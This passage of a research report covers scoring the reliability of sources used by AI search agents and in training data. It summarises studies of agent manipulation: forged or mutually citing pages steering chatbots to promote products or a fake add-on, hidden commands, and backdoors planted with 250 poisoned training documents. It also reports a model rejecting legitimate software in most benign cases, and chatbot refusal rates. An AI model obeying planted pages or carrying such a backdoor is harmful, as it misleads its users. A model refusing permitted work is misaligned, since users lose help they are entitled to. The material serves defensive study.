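ElSalamouny and colleagues also show that decay limits how much evidence a system can accumulate. If each new observation multiplies the weight of the old ones by 0.9, the total never exceeds the weight of ten new observations. For very stable sources, the error depended heavily on the exact rate of decay, and they found no established way to choose it. An earlier proposal set the rate from the number of observations over which a source's behaviour stays the same, but included no method for estimating that number.

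A builder who has old records can choose the half-life by experiment. The system replays the records with several half-lives, predicts each result from those before it, and keeps the half-life with the smallest error. Tools and newspapers should have separate tests. The records also need to include some sources that became unreliable, or the test will favour a half-life that is too long.

### Moving averages, penalties and alarms

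Many systems for AI agents use a simpler rule, the moving average. It replaces the old score with a mixture of that score and the latest result:

new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × latest result

If *a* is 0.1, each new result makes up 10% of the score, and its influence halves after about seven more results. The system has to store only one number per source, but that number doesn't show how much confidence to place in the score. A moving average suits sources with a steady flow of results, as long as the system also counts them.

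Smoothing can hide real differences if there are too few results. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 20 agents that shared out 250 tasks over 50 rounds. All started with a reputation of 0.5 and finished between just 0.43 and 0.56. Qi and colleagues suggest that the agents behaved alike, but this is hard to reconcile with an average task quality of 0.82, which should have pulled most of the scores well above 0.5. Whatever the cause, a system could hardly have used these scores to tell good agents from bad ones.

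Some rules lower a score faster than they raise it. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta score for agents that may turn malicious, and counts each unsafe action several times as heavily as a safe one. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) uses a rule like a moving average, in which trust grows at a rate of about 0.10 and erodes at about 0.30. With those rates in a plain moving average, one mistake lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.63, and the source needs 13 correct results in a row to get back to 0.90.

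The usual argument for such rules is that people react this way. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites data from eBay, where a seller's first negative rating causes a sharp drop in sales and further negative ratings follow more quickly. It also notes that people sometimes gain and lose trust at the same rate. Either way, data on how buyers respond to a bad rating don't show a builder how to estimate a seller's reliability.

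If wrong answers count more than right ones, the score no longer estimates reliability. When they count five times as much, the *Courier* scores 0.63 although 90% of its statements were correct, so a careful newspaper that makes occasional mistakes can look like a poor one. It is usually better to count right and wrong answers equally and require a higher score when the decision is risky. A heavy penalty makes more sense for evidence of malicious intent, such as commands hidden in a tool's output, than for a wrong number, which may be an honest mistake.

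*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate formulas for rewards and penalties, but the published penalty formula penalizes bad work less than mediocre work. When an agent's work falls below a set standard, the formula subtracts 0.1 × work score × reputation. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 would lose 0.025 for work that scored 0.5, but only 0.005 for work that scored 0.1. According to the paper's text, worse work should bring a larger penalty, which would happen if the formula used one minus the work score.

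A change-point alarm keeps the long record and watches for a sudden break in it. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, keeps a running total for each trader in an online market. The method assumes that an honest trader gets positive ratings 90% of the time and a dishonest one 70%. Each rating changes the total according to which kind of trader it fits better:

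- a positive rating adds ln(0.7/0.9), which is −0.25;
- a negative rating adds ln(0.3/0.1), which is +1.10;
- if the total falls below zero, the system resets it to zero.

The alarm goes off when the total reaches 3. In the example of the source that changed hands, the total is still zero after 40 correct reports. Each false report then adds 1.10, so the third brings the total to 3.30 and sets off the alarm. This is just as quick as the three-day half-life, which brings the score down to 0.5 in the same time. But the alarm method leaves the old record intact, and the source would also keep its record if it had only gone quiet for nine days.

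After an alarm, Butt's system gives negative ratings a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.10 in its moving average, gives positive ones a weight of 0.05, and caps the final score at 0.30. The next table applies these rules to the same source and gives the long-run average score that each rule would produce for a source whose accuracy stays at 90%.

| Update rule | Score reaches 0.5 or less on | Long-run score for 90% reliability |
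|---|---|---|
| Beta, no decay | 40th false report | 0.90 |
| Beta, wrong answers count five times | 8th | 0.64 |
| Moving average, 10% weight | 7th | 0.90 |
| Moving average, 10% for right and 30% for wrong | 2nd | 0.75 |
| Moving average with alarm | 3rd | 0.90 until a false alarm, then at most 0.30 |

False alarms are the main danger. With these settings, a source that stays right 90% of the time would set off the alarm about once every 240 checks on average, because a few errors will sometimes fall close together. The flag never clears in Butt's system, so an honest source checked once a day would probably be flagged for good within a year. An alarm seems more useful as a reason to look at the source again, and perhaps to start a new record, than as a permanent verdict.

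Butt tested the method on 35,592 ratings from Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace for trading bitcoin, after replacing a fifth of the traders with simulated attackers. The test measured how often each method ranked a random honest trader above a random attacker, where guessing would give 50%. The alarm system scored 74.9%, an ordinary moving average 70.4% and a simple mean of the ratings 55.8%. The gain is modest and seems to be limited by a lack of data. Half of the traders had no more than two ratings, and depending on the type of attack, only 19% to 59% of the attackers received enough ratings for the alarm to work.

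The alarm also depends on treating each rating as either good or bad. When Butt applied the same changes in weight to ratings on a finer scale, the result fell to 61.0%, below that of the ordinary moving average, because more than half of the original ratings were +1. Alarms therefore suit sources with long records of yes-or-no checks, such as a software tool whose answers are either right or wrong.

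### Separate scores for separate topics

A system can also keep a separate score for each subject. Suppose that, of the *Courier*'s 20 statements, all 12 about local government were correct and six of the eight about health were correct. Its Beta scores would be 0.93 for local government and 0.70 for health, compared with 0.86 overall. A system answering a medical question would use the health score.

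CRT scores each agent separately on each topic. An agent with an excellent record in programming starts at 0.5 the first time it writes about medicine, which prevents it from building up trust on easy questions and using it where the stakes are higher. In a test on synthetic data with separate scores for each source and question, CRT used the scores to help decide which of two conflicting entries to keep. It settled 58% of the conflicts, and in 12.7% of those it chose a wrong entry when a correct one was available. With every source's score fixed at 0.5, it settled only 33%, and the error rate rose to 15.5%. Separate scores clearly helped in this test, but the researchers had built the differences between sources into the data.

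Separate scores for topics, like separate scores for reporters, leave less evidence for each score. With ten topics, the *Courier*'s 20 checks would average two per topic. *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) divides its records by type of source, type of event and how far ahead the forecast looks. When a forecast proves right or wrong, the system counts the result for or against the sources that the model cited for it. The system shrinks scores that rest on few results. It also limits how much the scores can affect the choice of documents, because a source that does well early would otherwise be retrieved and cited more often, and so collect more of the evidence.

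A compromise is to treat topics like sites with the same owner and start each one at the source's overall score, giving that score a small weight. Suppose the *Courier* begins to cover farming, and two of its first three statements are correct. On their own, these checks give 0.60. If the overall score of 0.86 counts as four earlier observations, the result is (2 + 4 × 0.86) / (3 + 4), or 0.78. The score then moves towards the true figure for farming as more checks come in. This works well for ordinary publishers with few checks. CRT's strict separation works better where someone might build up a reputation to misuse it, or where skill in one subject is weak evidence of skill in another.

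### Language models as raters

All of these formulas take the observations as given, so biased observations produce a biased score. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time, and the checks confirm all its correct statements but catch only half of its false ones. Out of 100 statements, the record will contain 60 right and 20 wrong. The score settles near 0.75, and more evidence of the same kind makes the system more confident in the wrong figure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) finds the same problem in a moving average that stays unchanged when a deception goes undetected.

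The best observations come from outside the system, such as confirmation that a bridge reopened on the predicted day. CRT changes an agent's score only after an external check like this. But most of what AI agents read and use will never be checked this way, so some systems use ratings from language models.

Cairn has an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that rates web searches and tools automatically. After each search or use of a tool, the add-on sends the request and an excerpt of the result to a small language model, which returns a rating with a written reason. Ordinary software then checks that the rating is formatted correctly and sends it to Cairn. A rating can include separate marks for accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two measures of how much text the tool makes the agent process. An agent that needs accurate facts should look at the accuracy mark,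 because a cheap and fast tool can get a good overall rating while returning poor data.

Cairn stores every rating permanently, so that its operators can recalculate all the scores and agents can read the reasons behind them. Agents can also describe a task and search those reasons for a suitable tool. Chard and colleagues tested the search on 894 past tasks, and the tool or data source that the agent had used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time. For tools and sources with mostly negative ratings, the figure was 34%, because descriptions of failures tend to resemble the original task less. An agent that finds no warning about a tool therefore can't conclude that the tool is safe.

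CRT's design rests partly on objections to judge models. These models can favour an answer because of its position or length, and their verdicts can change with the order of the text they are given. Rerunning a decision is not guaranteed to produce the same result. The text they read may also contain commands meant to sway the verdict.

It helps to let the model judge only what happened and leave the arithmetic to a fixed formula. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents give every other party a mark from 0 to 1 after each round and add it to a moving average. Their instructions ask for a mark of 0.5 when a round gave no clear evidence, but the formula treats that as a mediocre performance. If the latest round counts for 30%, a party with a score of 0.90 drops to 0.78 without having done anything wrong. When there is no evidence, the score should stay as it is.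 The agents also have to calculate the average themselves, which ordinary software should do instead.

Lou and colleagues go further and let the agents under evaluation rate each other's work. Ratings from agents with better reputations count for more, but under their formula a rater with a perfect reputation has only 2.7 times the influence of one with a reputation of zero. All the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to perform well, moderately or badly. An agent told to give wrong answers is easier to spot than one that makes mistakes without noticing, and judges built on the same model may well miss those mistakes too.

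The largest test of a judge model among these systems is the Moltbook study, in which Chard and colleagues compared agents' grades with their karma. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, produced 14,966 ratings of 5,000 agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, while 10% averaged below 0.35. Agents in the low group mostly seemed well-meaning, averaging 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning. The judge also flagged 18 attempts to slip instructions to other agents.

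Rated quality was as weakly correlated with upvotes (0.03) as with karma. The judge saw at most three comments from each agent, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong one should still have been visible among 5,000 agents. Shrinkage had a large effect on samples this small. The researchers gave each rating half weight, so even an agent with three perfect ratings reached a final score of only 0.57, with a confidence of 0.33.

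To see whether the ratings depended on the choice of judge, the researchers had a second model, Claude Sonnet, rate 3,306 of the comments again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85. The models agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments, but differed by an average of 0.23 on those near the middle of the scale, so a middling rating from one judge is weak evidence.

This agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because nobody checked whether the comments were true. Two language models trained on similar text may both give high ratings to a fluent, well-argued comment that is false. A builder who wants to use such ratings as evidence of reliability should first have people check a few hundred of the rated statements. If the judge gave high ratings to 40% of the false statements, the builder will know that the scores are too high,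 and roughly by how much.

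## Acting on scores when a system searches and answers

When a search returns a low-scored page, the system can remove it, rank it lower, give it less weight, show a label beside it, ask for a second source, or decline to answer. These actions usually lead to the same answer when good sources are available, but their results differ much more when good sources are missing.

### One question and five pages

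Suppose a user asks when the Northgate bridge will reopen, and the search returns five pages. The correct date is 3 May.

| Page | Relevance | Score | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written travel site | 0.95 | 0.20 | 19 April |
| Imitation local news site | 0.92 | 0.30 | 19 April |
| *Northgate Courier* | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 May |
| Forum comment | 0.84 | 0.50 (no evidence) | 19 April |
| Town council notice | 0.72 | 0.95 | 3 May |

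The next table applies each action to these pages. The last column shows what would happen if the *Courier* and the council had not yet published anything.

| Action | All five pages | Without the *Courier* and the council |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the scores and count pages | 19 April | 19 April |
| Remove pages scoring below 0.4 | 3 May | 19 April, from the forum comment alone |
| Rank by relevance × score and read the top three | 3 May | 19 April |
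| Add up the scores behind each date | 3 May, by 1.81 to 1.00 | 19 April, unopposed |
| Label each page and let the model decide | Probably 3 May | Probably 19 April, with a warning |
| Require two independent sources above 0.8 | 3 May, if the *Courier* did its own reporting | No date |
| Decline unless one source scores above 0.8 | 3 May | No date |

Removal is simple and certain, but it drops a page that scores 0.39 and keeps one that scores 0.41. It also loses anything useful on the removed pages. For example, blocking public platforms deprived Co-STORM of advice from people who had cancelled the same subscription. Ranking avoids the sharp cut-off. Here the *Courier* comes first with 0.77, then the council with 0.68 and the forum comment with 0.42. However, a ranking always puts some page first, even if every page is bad.

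Weighting has a similar problem, because enough low-scoring sources can outweigh a few high-scoring ones. Five more sites at 0.20 would raise the total for 19 April to 2.00, and the system would choose that date. RA-RAG's weighting formula and grouping sites by operator both reduce this risk. Asking for corroboration also depends on grouping, because if the *Courier* took its date from the council's notice, there is only one source for 3 May. The council is responsible for the bridge, so a sensible rule would accept its notice without a second source.

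The right threshold for declining depends on what a mistake would cost. If a right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *h*, and the answer is right with probability *p*, then answering is worthwhile when

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong date for the bridge does about as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when the probability that its answer is right is above 0.5. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when that probability is above 0.99. When only one source covers a question, the source's score is a rough first estimate of the probability.

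### Models already favour some sources

Ordinary software can remove, rank and weigh pages. Labeling a page works only if the model uses the label sensibly, and models already favor some sources over others.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the models which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. Most of the larger models strongly preferred some outlets, and they largely agreed on which ones. The smallest models had much weaker preferences.

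These preferences depend on how the source is named. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model seems not to have connected the handle with the organisation. Connecting a name with the wrong organisation is more dangerous, because an impostor could choose a name or handle that resembles a trusted one. A system should therefore look up the score by the page's verified address and ignore any name in the text.

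Some of the models' preferences are reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend, such as giving different weight to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices largely followed the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

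The models in that study were mostly small and from 2024 or 2025, but newer agents behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers to 12 agents that ran real web searches, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the list of results so that every item appeared once in each position. All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

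They also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. The typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the agent avoided. It chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

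To separate the effect of a site's name from other differences between sites, Song and colleagues swapped the displayed sources and left the titles and text unchanged. Every agent chose an item more often when it carried a preferred site's name. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products and smaller for hotels and papers.

The model tended to prefer sites whose items met more requirements, so its preference works much like a reputation score learned in training. But nobody can look up that score, correct it or tell how much evidence it rests on. If a search system has already ranked pages by its own scores, the model's preference adds a second adjustment that the builder did not ask for.

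Missing information strengthens the effect. When a shopper specified a price and the product page didn't list one, agents assumed their preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the site had no bearing on the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap had a larger effect, but this replaces one assumption about price with another.

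### Scores in the prompt and rules in code

The easiest way to use a score is to write it into the prompt, with an instruction such as "rely less on sources below 0.4". Several experiments suggest that models follow such instructions only some of the time.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its settings. They added one statement to each task and marked it as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, including a written policy on which sources the agent could use. Changing the marker changed what five open-weight models did in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it.

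Marking a conflicting statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the actions and made 1.2% wrong. The statement still raised the models' error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, even though the prompt marked it as untrusted and the policy ruled it out. Without the policy, the error rate was 14.9%. The policy's effect varied greatly between models. It cut Mistral's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not reduce DeepSeek-V2-Lite's.

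One of the tasks shows how an untrusted note can do harm later, even if it has no visible effect at first. A traveller had asked for two bags, but an old stored note gave a preference for four. Qwen3-4B correctly booked two. When the researchers deleted the traveller's current request, the model booked four. When they also deleted the old note, it went back to two. A low-scored page that a model seems to ignore could similarly influence the answer once the good pages are missing.

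The markers in this study stood for permission to decide an action, which differs slightly from a record of accuracy. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested something closer to ordinary search. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with invented pages promoting a product or service. On average, the models recommended the promoted product or service in 13.4% of attacks, and the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

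Hidden commands addressed to the agent worked in only 0.3% of attempts, so these models had evidently learned to refuse them, but many still accepted false evidence. A single page with forged credentials worked in 14.2% of attempts, and three pages that seemed to agree independently worked in 24.8%. The most effective attack, which worked in 37.2%, used an official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both.

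The researchers also varied the number of invented pages in their tests of Gemini 3 Flash. One page succeeded 39% of the time, two different pages that seemed to agree succeeded 55% of the time, and three succeeded 77% of the time. Repeating a single page made no difference. The model recognised exact copies but not different pages by the same author. This strongly supports grouping related sites before giving them to the model, which is unlikely to group them reliably itself.

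A defensive prompt telling the models to examine and compare their sources lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts can supplement checks on where pages come from and whether they are independent, but can't replace them. These rates apply to cases where the attacker has already got the pages into the search results, which is often the hard part.

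General suspicion can also lead a system to reject legitimate software. Asked to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the software or its add-ons in eight of ten cases when there was no attack. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers without an attack, but under attack it recommended an invented add-on all ten times and supplied the command to install it. A score for each source would at least let a system distrust some pages without rejecting the rest.

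Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, compared a fixed safety prompt with a change to the ranking. They studied pages rewritten, without changing the facts, to make AI search systems cite them more often. Their defence, GEO Defender, uses a small ranking model, trained on examples of rewritten pages, to decide which pages go to the main model. A page can keep its place, move down or drop out. GEO Defender also gives the main model written advice drawn from earlier successes and failures.

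Across five models, answers used the rewritten page 50.3% of the time with no defence, 47.0% with the fixed safety prompt and 6.2% with GEO Defender. The researchers also tested the two parts separately on GPT-5.5.

| Defence on GPT-5.5 | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages, compared with a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed safety prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
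| New ranking only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Detailed advice in the prompt kept the rewritten page out about as well as the new ranking did, but it also made the model use fewer of the ordinary pages, which the ranking did not. GEO Defender judges how a page is written and keeps no record of its source, so the results don't show how well a reputation score would work. A "successful attack" here means an undeserved citation, and the answer may still have been correct.

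These experiments suggest enforcing scores in code. If a source should have no influence, it is safest to keep its text out of the prompt. If it should have a little influence, the system can get an answer from each source separately and weigh the answers itself, as RA-RAG does. The system can also hide the sources' names from the model while it reads and put them back in the citations, though in Song and colleagues' tests, hiding names and addresses weakened the agents' preferences without removing them. The prompt is still a good place for instructions about wording, such as how to describe a disagreement between sources.

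### The dispute over the Pravda network

Companies rarely explain how their chatbots choose sources, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who ask the chatbots questions and examine the answers. The best-known case concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that republish and translate large amounts of material.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It said the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods in bulk so that the models would absorb them in training or find them in searches.

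In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

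They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim even when they identified it as disinformation. Their own explanation is the *data void*, a question on which few or no reliable sources have published, and the citations support it. Five questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20 citations in 160 answers, and five of NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160. Three questions on widely covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none in 96.

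The explanation fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda sites and seldom endorsed the claims. Gemini's false answers may have come from other sites, its training data or its own errors, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model made them up. A system that only removed Pravda links from its citations would probably have left most of these false answers unchanged.

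The two explanations are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them. Whether this was deliberate matters to governments, but a search system should give the sites a low score either way, and its designers should expect the sites to appear mainly where better sources are absent.

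### How the choice of questions affects an audit

Later audits have covered more languages and kinds of source. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The study tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages on five topics related to the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that the study attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for such a view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

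A citation does not mean that the chatbot repeated a falsehood. A Russian ministry's website is a good source for what the ministry has said, which is one reason to score a source separately for each topic. ChatGPT's use of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that reappeared on an Azerbaijani site is harder to excuse. A score attached only to RT's own domain would not have covered that copy.

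The chatbots did better in August 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, supplied by NewsGuard. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots, and NPR judged the answers. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than search engines did, counting a search as unchallenged when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than chatbots or search engines, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

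NPR's standard was strict because it counted muddled answers as failures. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. Both points are fair, but the second is weaker when the context comes late. When asked about a story falsely attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*, Meta AI first presented the story as genuine and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

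The chatbots did much worse in September 2026 with partisan websites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues covered by 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), quoting the NewsGuard analysts' article in *Politico* magazine, 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

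| Audit | How the auditors chose the questions | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | From false claims on Pravda sites | Answers repeating a claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Some from NewsGuard, some broad, some obscure | Answers supporting a claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Five war topics, from neutral to loaded | Citations of Russian state sources | 18% |
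| NPR | From 15 recent false stories | Answers that failed to debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | From topics the 12 sites had covered | Citations of those sites | 48.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the second and third columns. An auditor who starts from a bad site's own stories is looking where that site is most likely to appear. This can reveal weaknesses, but the resulting percentage is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see. The choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain the high figure for September 2026, however, because NPR's more general questions about House races also led ChatGPT to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*'s network in about half of its answers. Local politics has many small data voids, and these sites publish a lot about it.

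The language of a question may also affect how chatbots use sources. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between five European languages. But when NewsGuard asked in Mandarin about a petition against Taiwan's president, Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets, and DeepSeek cited Russian state media. When NPR asked ChatGPT a similar question in English, it noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. These are single answers from different chatbots, so they show a possible problem but not how large it is.

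NewsGuard sells source ratings, including to AI companies, so an audit that finds chatbots relying on bad sources helps advertise those ratings. That is a reason to want its questions and answers published in full, especially for the March 2025 audit, but not to dismiss the results. Chatbots did fairly well in the NPR test, which used false stories selected by NewsGuard, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, using its own questions, found a weakness similar to the one NewsGuard reported.

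None of these audits measured how often people receive false answers in everyday use. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies release aggregate data on how people use chatbots, which would help answer that question. A company that runs a chatbot can already investigate it better than any outside auditor by drawing a random sample of its users' questions, removing personal details and checking which sources the answers relied on.

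### When only low-scored sources cover a question

In the bridge example without the *Courier* and the council, most of the actions produced the wrong date. Ranking and weighting only compare the available pages with each other, so the best page still has the most influence even when all of them are poor. Removal applies a fixed minimum, but the forum comment passed it with a neutral score of 0.50 that was based on no evidence. A system also needs a minimum score and a minimum confidence for answering. If no source meets both, ordinary software should detect this and switch to a different procedure.

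The first step in that procedure is to search again, including in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that an AI tool had found and summarised for him the only source debunking some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. The system can also look for whoever would know the answer first-hand, such as the council that runs the bridge. It must not lower the minimum score until a source passes.

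If the second search fails, the system should consider whether the lack of coverage is evidence against the story. Thousands of foreign soldiers staying illegally in France would probably have led to official statements and widespread news coverage, so finding neither is good evidence that the story is false. A true story about a small bridge might get no coverage, so finding none proves very little.

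The forum comment may still be worth mentioning, because its author has no record, good or bad, and might work on the bridge. A fair answer would be, "I found no reliable source for the reopening date. One unverified comment gives 19 April, so check with the council before you travel." This puts the warning first, unlike Meta AI's answer about *Le Point*. The system can leave out the two sites with poor records because they add nothing to the answer.

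For a question about a drug dose, the system should give no figure and direct the user to a pharmacist or doctor. But a system that declines too often withholds sound answers as well as false ones, as NewsGuard's audits suggest. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If the remaining answers were sound, their share rose from 51% to 65%, so sound and false answers replaced the refusals in nearly equal numbers.

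A system can tell the user that reliable sources are missing, which is an option between answering and refusing. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warning banners for data voids and pass the warnings to the chatbots that use them. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the voids. A system can help by listing the questions for which it found no adequate source. If the list shows that hundreds of people have asked about the bridge, the *Courier* has a reason to ring the council.

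## Using scores in training: documents, raters, user accounts and devices

A bad source in a model's training can affect every answer the model later gives. Developers can score the documents they collect, the people who rate a model's answers, the accounts those people use and, in some systems, the devices that take part in training.

### How developers weight training text

A developer usually combines text from many collections and gives each one a weight, which sets how often the model trains on it. Doubling a collection's weight makes the model train on it twice as often. Projects that publish their recipes set these weights in very different ways.

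*OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for outsiders to audit, weights its sources only by size. The developers rely on the filtering that each collection's publisher has already done. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, comes closer to scoring sources. Its developers trained separate models on individual sources and gave more weight to those that produced better models, with the model reading a source up to six times in a run of a trillion tokens. They assumed that small sources were good and gave them six readings too. This is the opposite of shrinkage, because a source could get the highest weight just for being small.

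Other projects weight individual documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics, ranks the pages in each topic by a program's estimate of their quality, and includes several copies of the top 5%. *K2-V2* (2025) weights documents by how many copies exist on the web. A document with two to five copies gets a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand gets 10. *K2-V2* describes duplication as an indirect sign of quality, but like popularity, it can be manipulated. A network that republishes its articles on hundreds of sites could increase their weight, unless another filter removed them first.

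None of these rules measures whether a source's statements are true. The filters used to build Dolma 3, the collection that Graf and colleagues used to test planted comments, don't measure this either. They include blocklists of web addresses, limits on length and repetition, and checks of language and quality. Only 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction passed the filters. But only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the planted comments.

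Commercial developers disclose less about how they weight training data. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used to clean the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, its crawler respects website owners' instructions not to collect their pages "where appropriate", but this filters pages by permission rather than reliability.

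In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the official template calls for the main datasets and a summary of the top 10% of scraped domains, measured by the amount of text taken from each. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the summaries were very hard to find. Even a complete list of domains by size would not show how much weight the developer gave each one, or whether anyone had checked its accuracy.

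### Why a nearly clean source can still do harm

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of documents an attacker planted mattered much more than their share of the training data. Source weights are therefore a weaker defence than they would be if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data.

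Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A behaviour that appears only after such a trigger is called a *backdoor*. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

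The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. It is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. In smaller experiments, the number of planted examples also largely determined whether a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model, or for a subtler change in what a model treats as true.

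Still, a number this small is a serious problem for source scores. Suppose 250 of a website's million pages are planted, so the site is 99.975% clean. A developer who checks 1,000 pages at random has a 22% chance of finding at least one planted page, and would need to check about 12,000 for a 95% chance. If the 1,000 checks find no problems, the Beta formula gives the site a score of 0.999. An attacker could also put one page on each of 250 sites, or take over expired domains.

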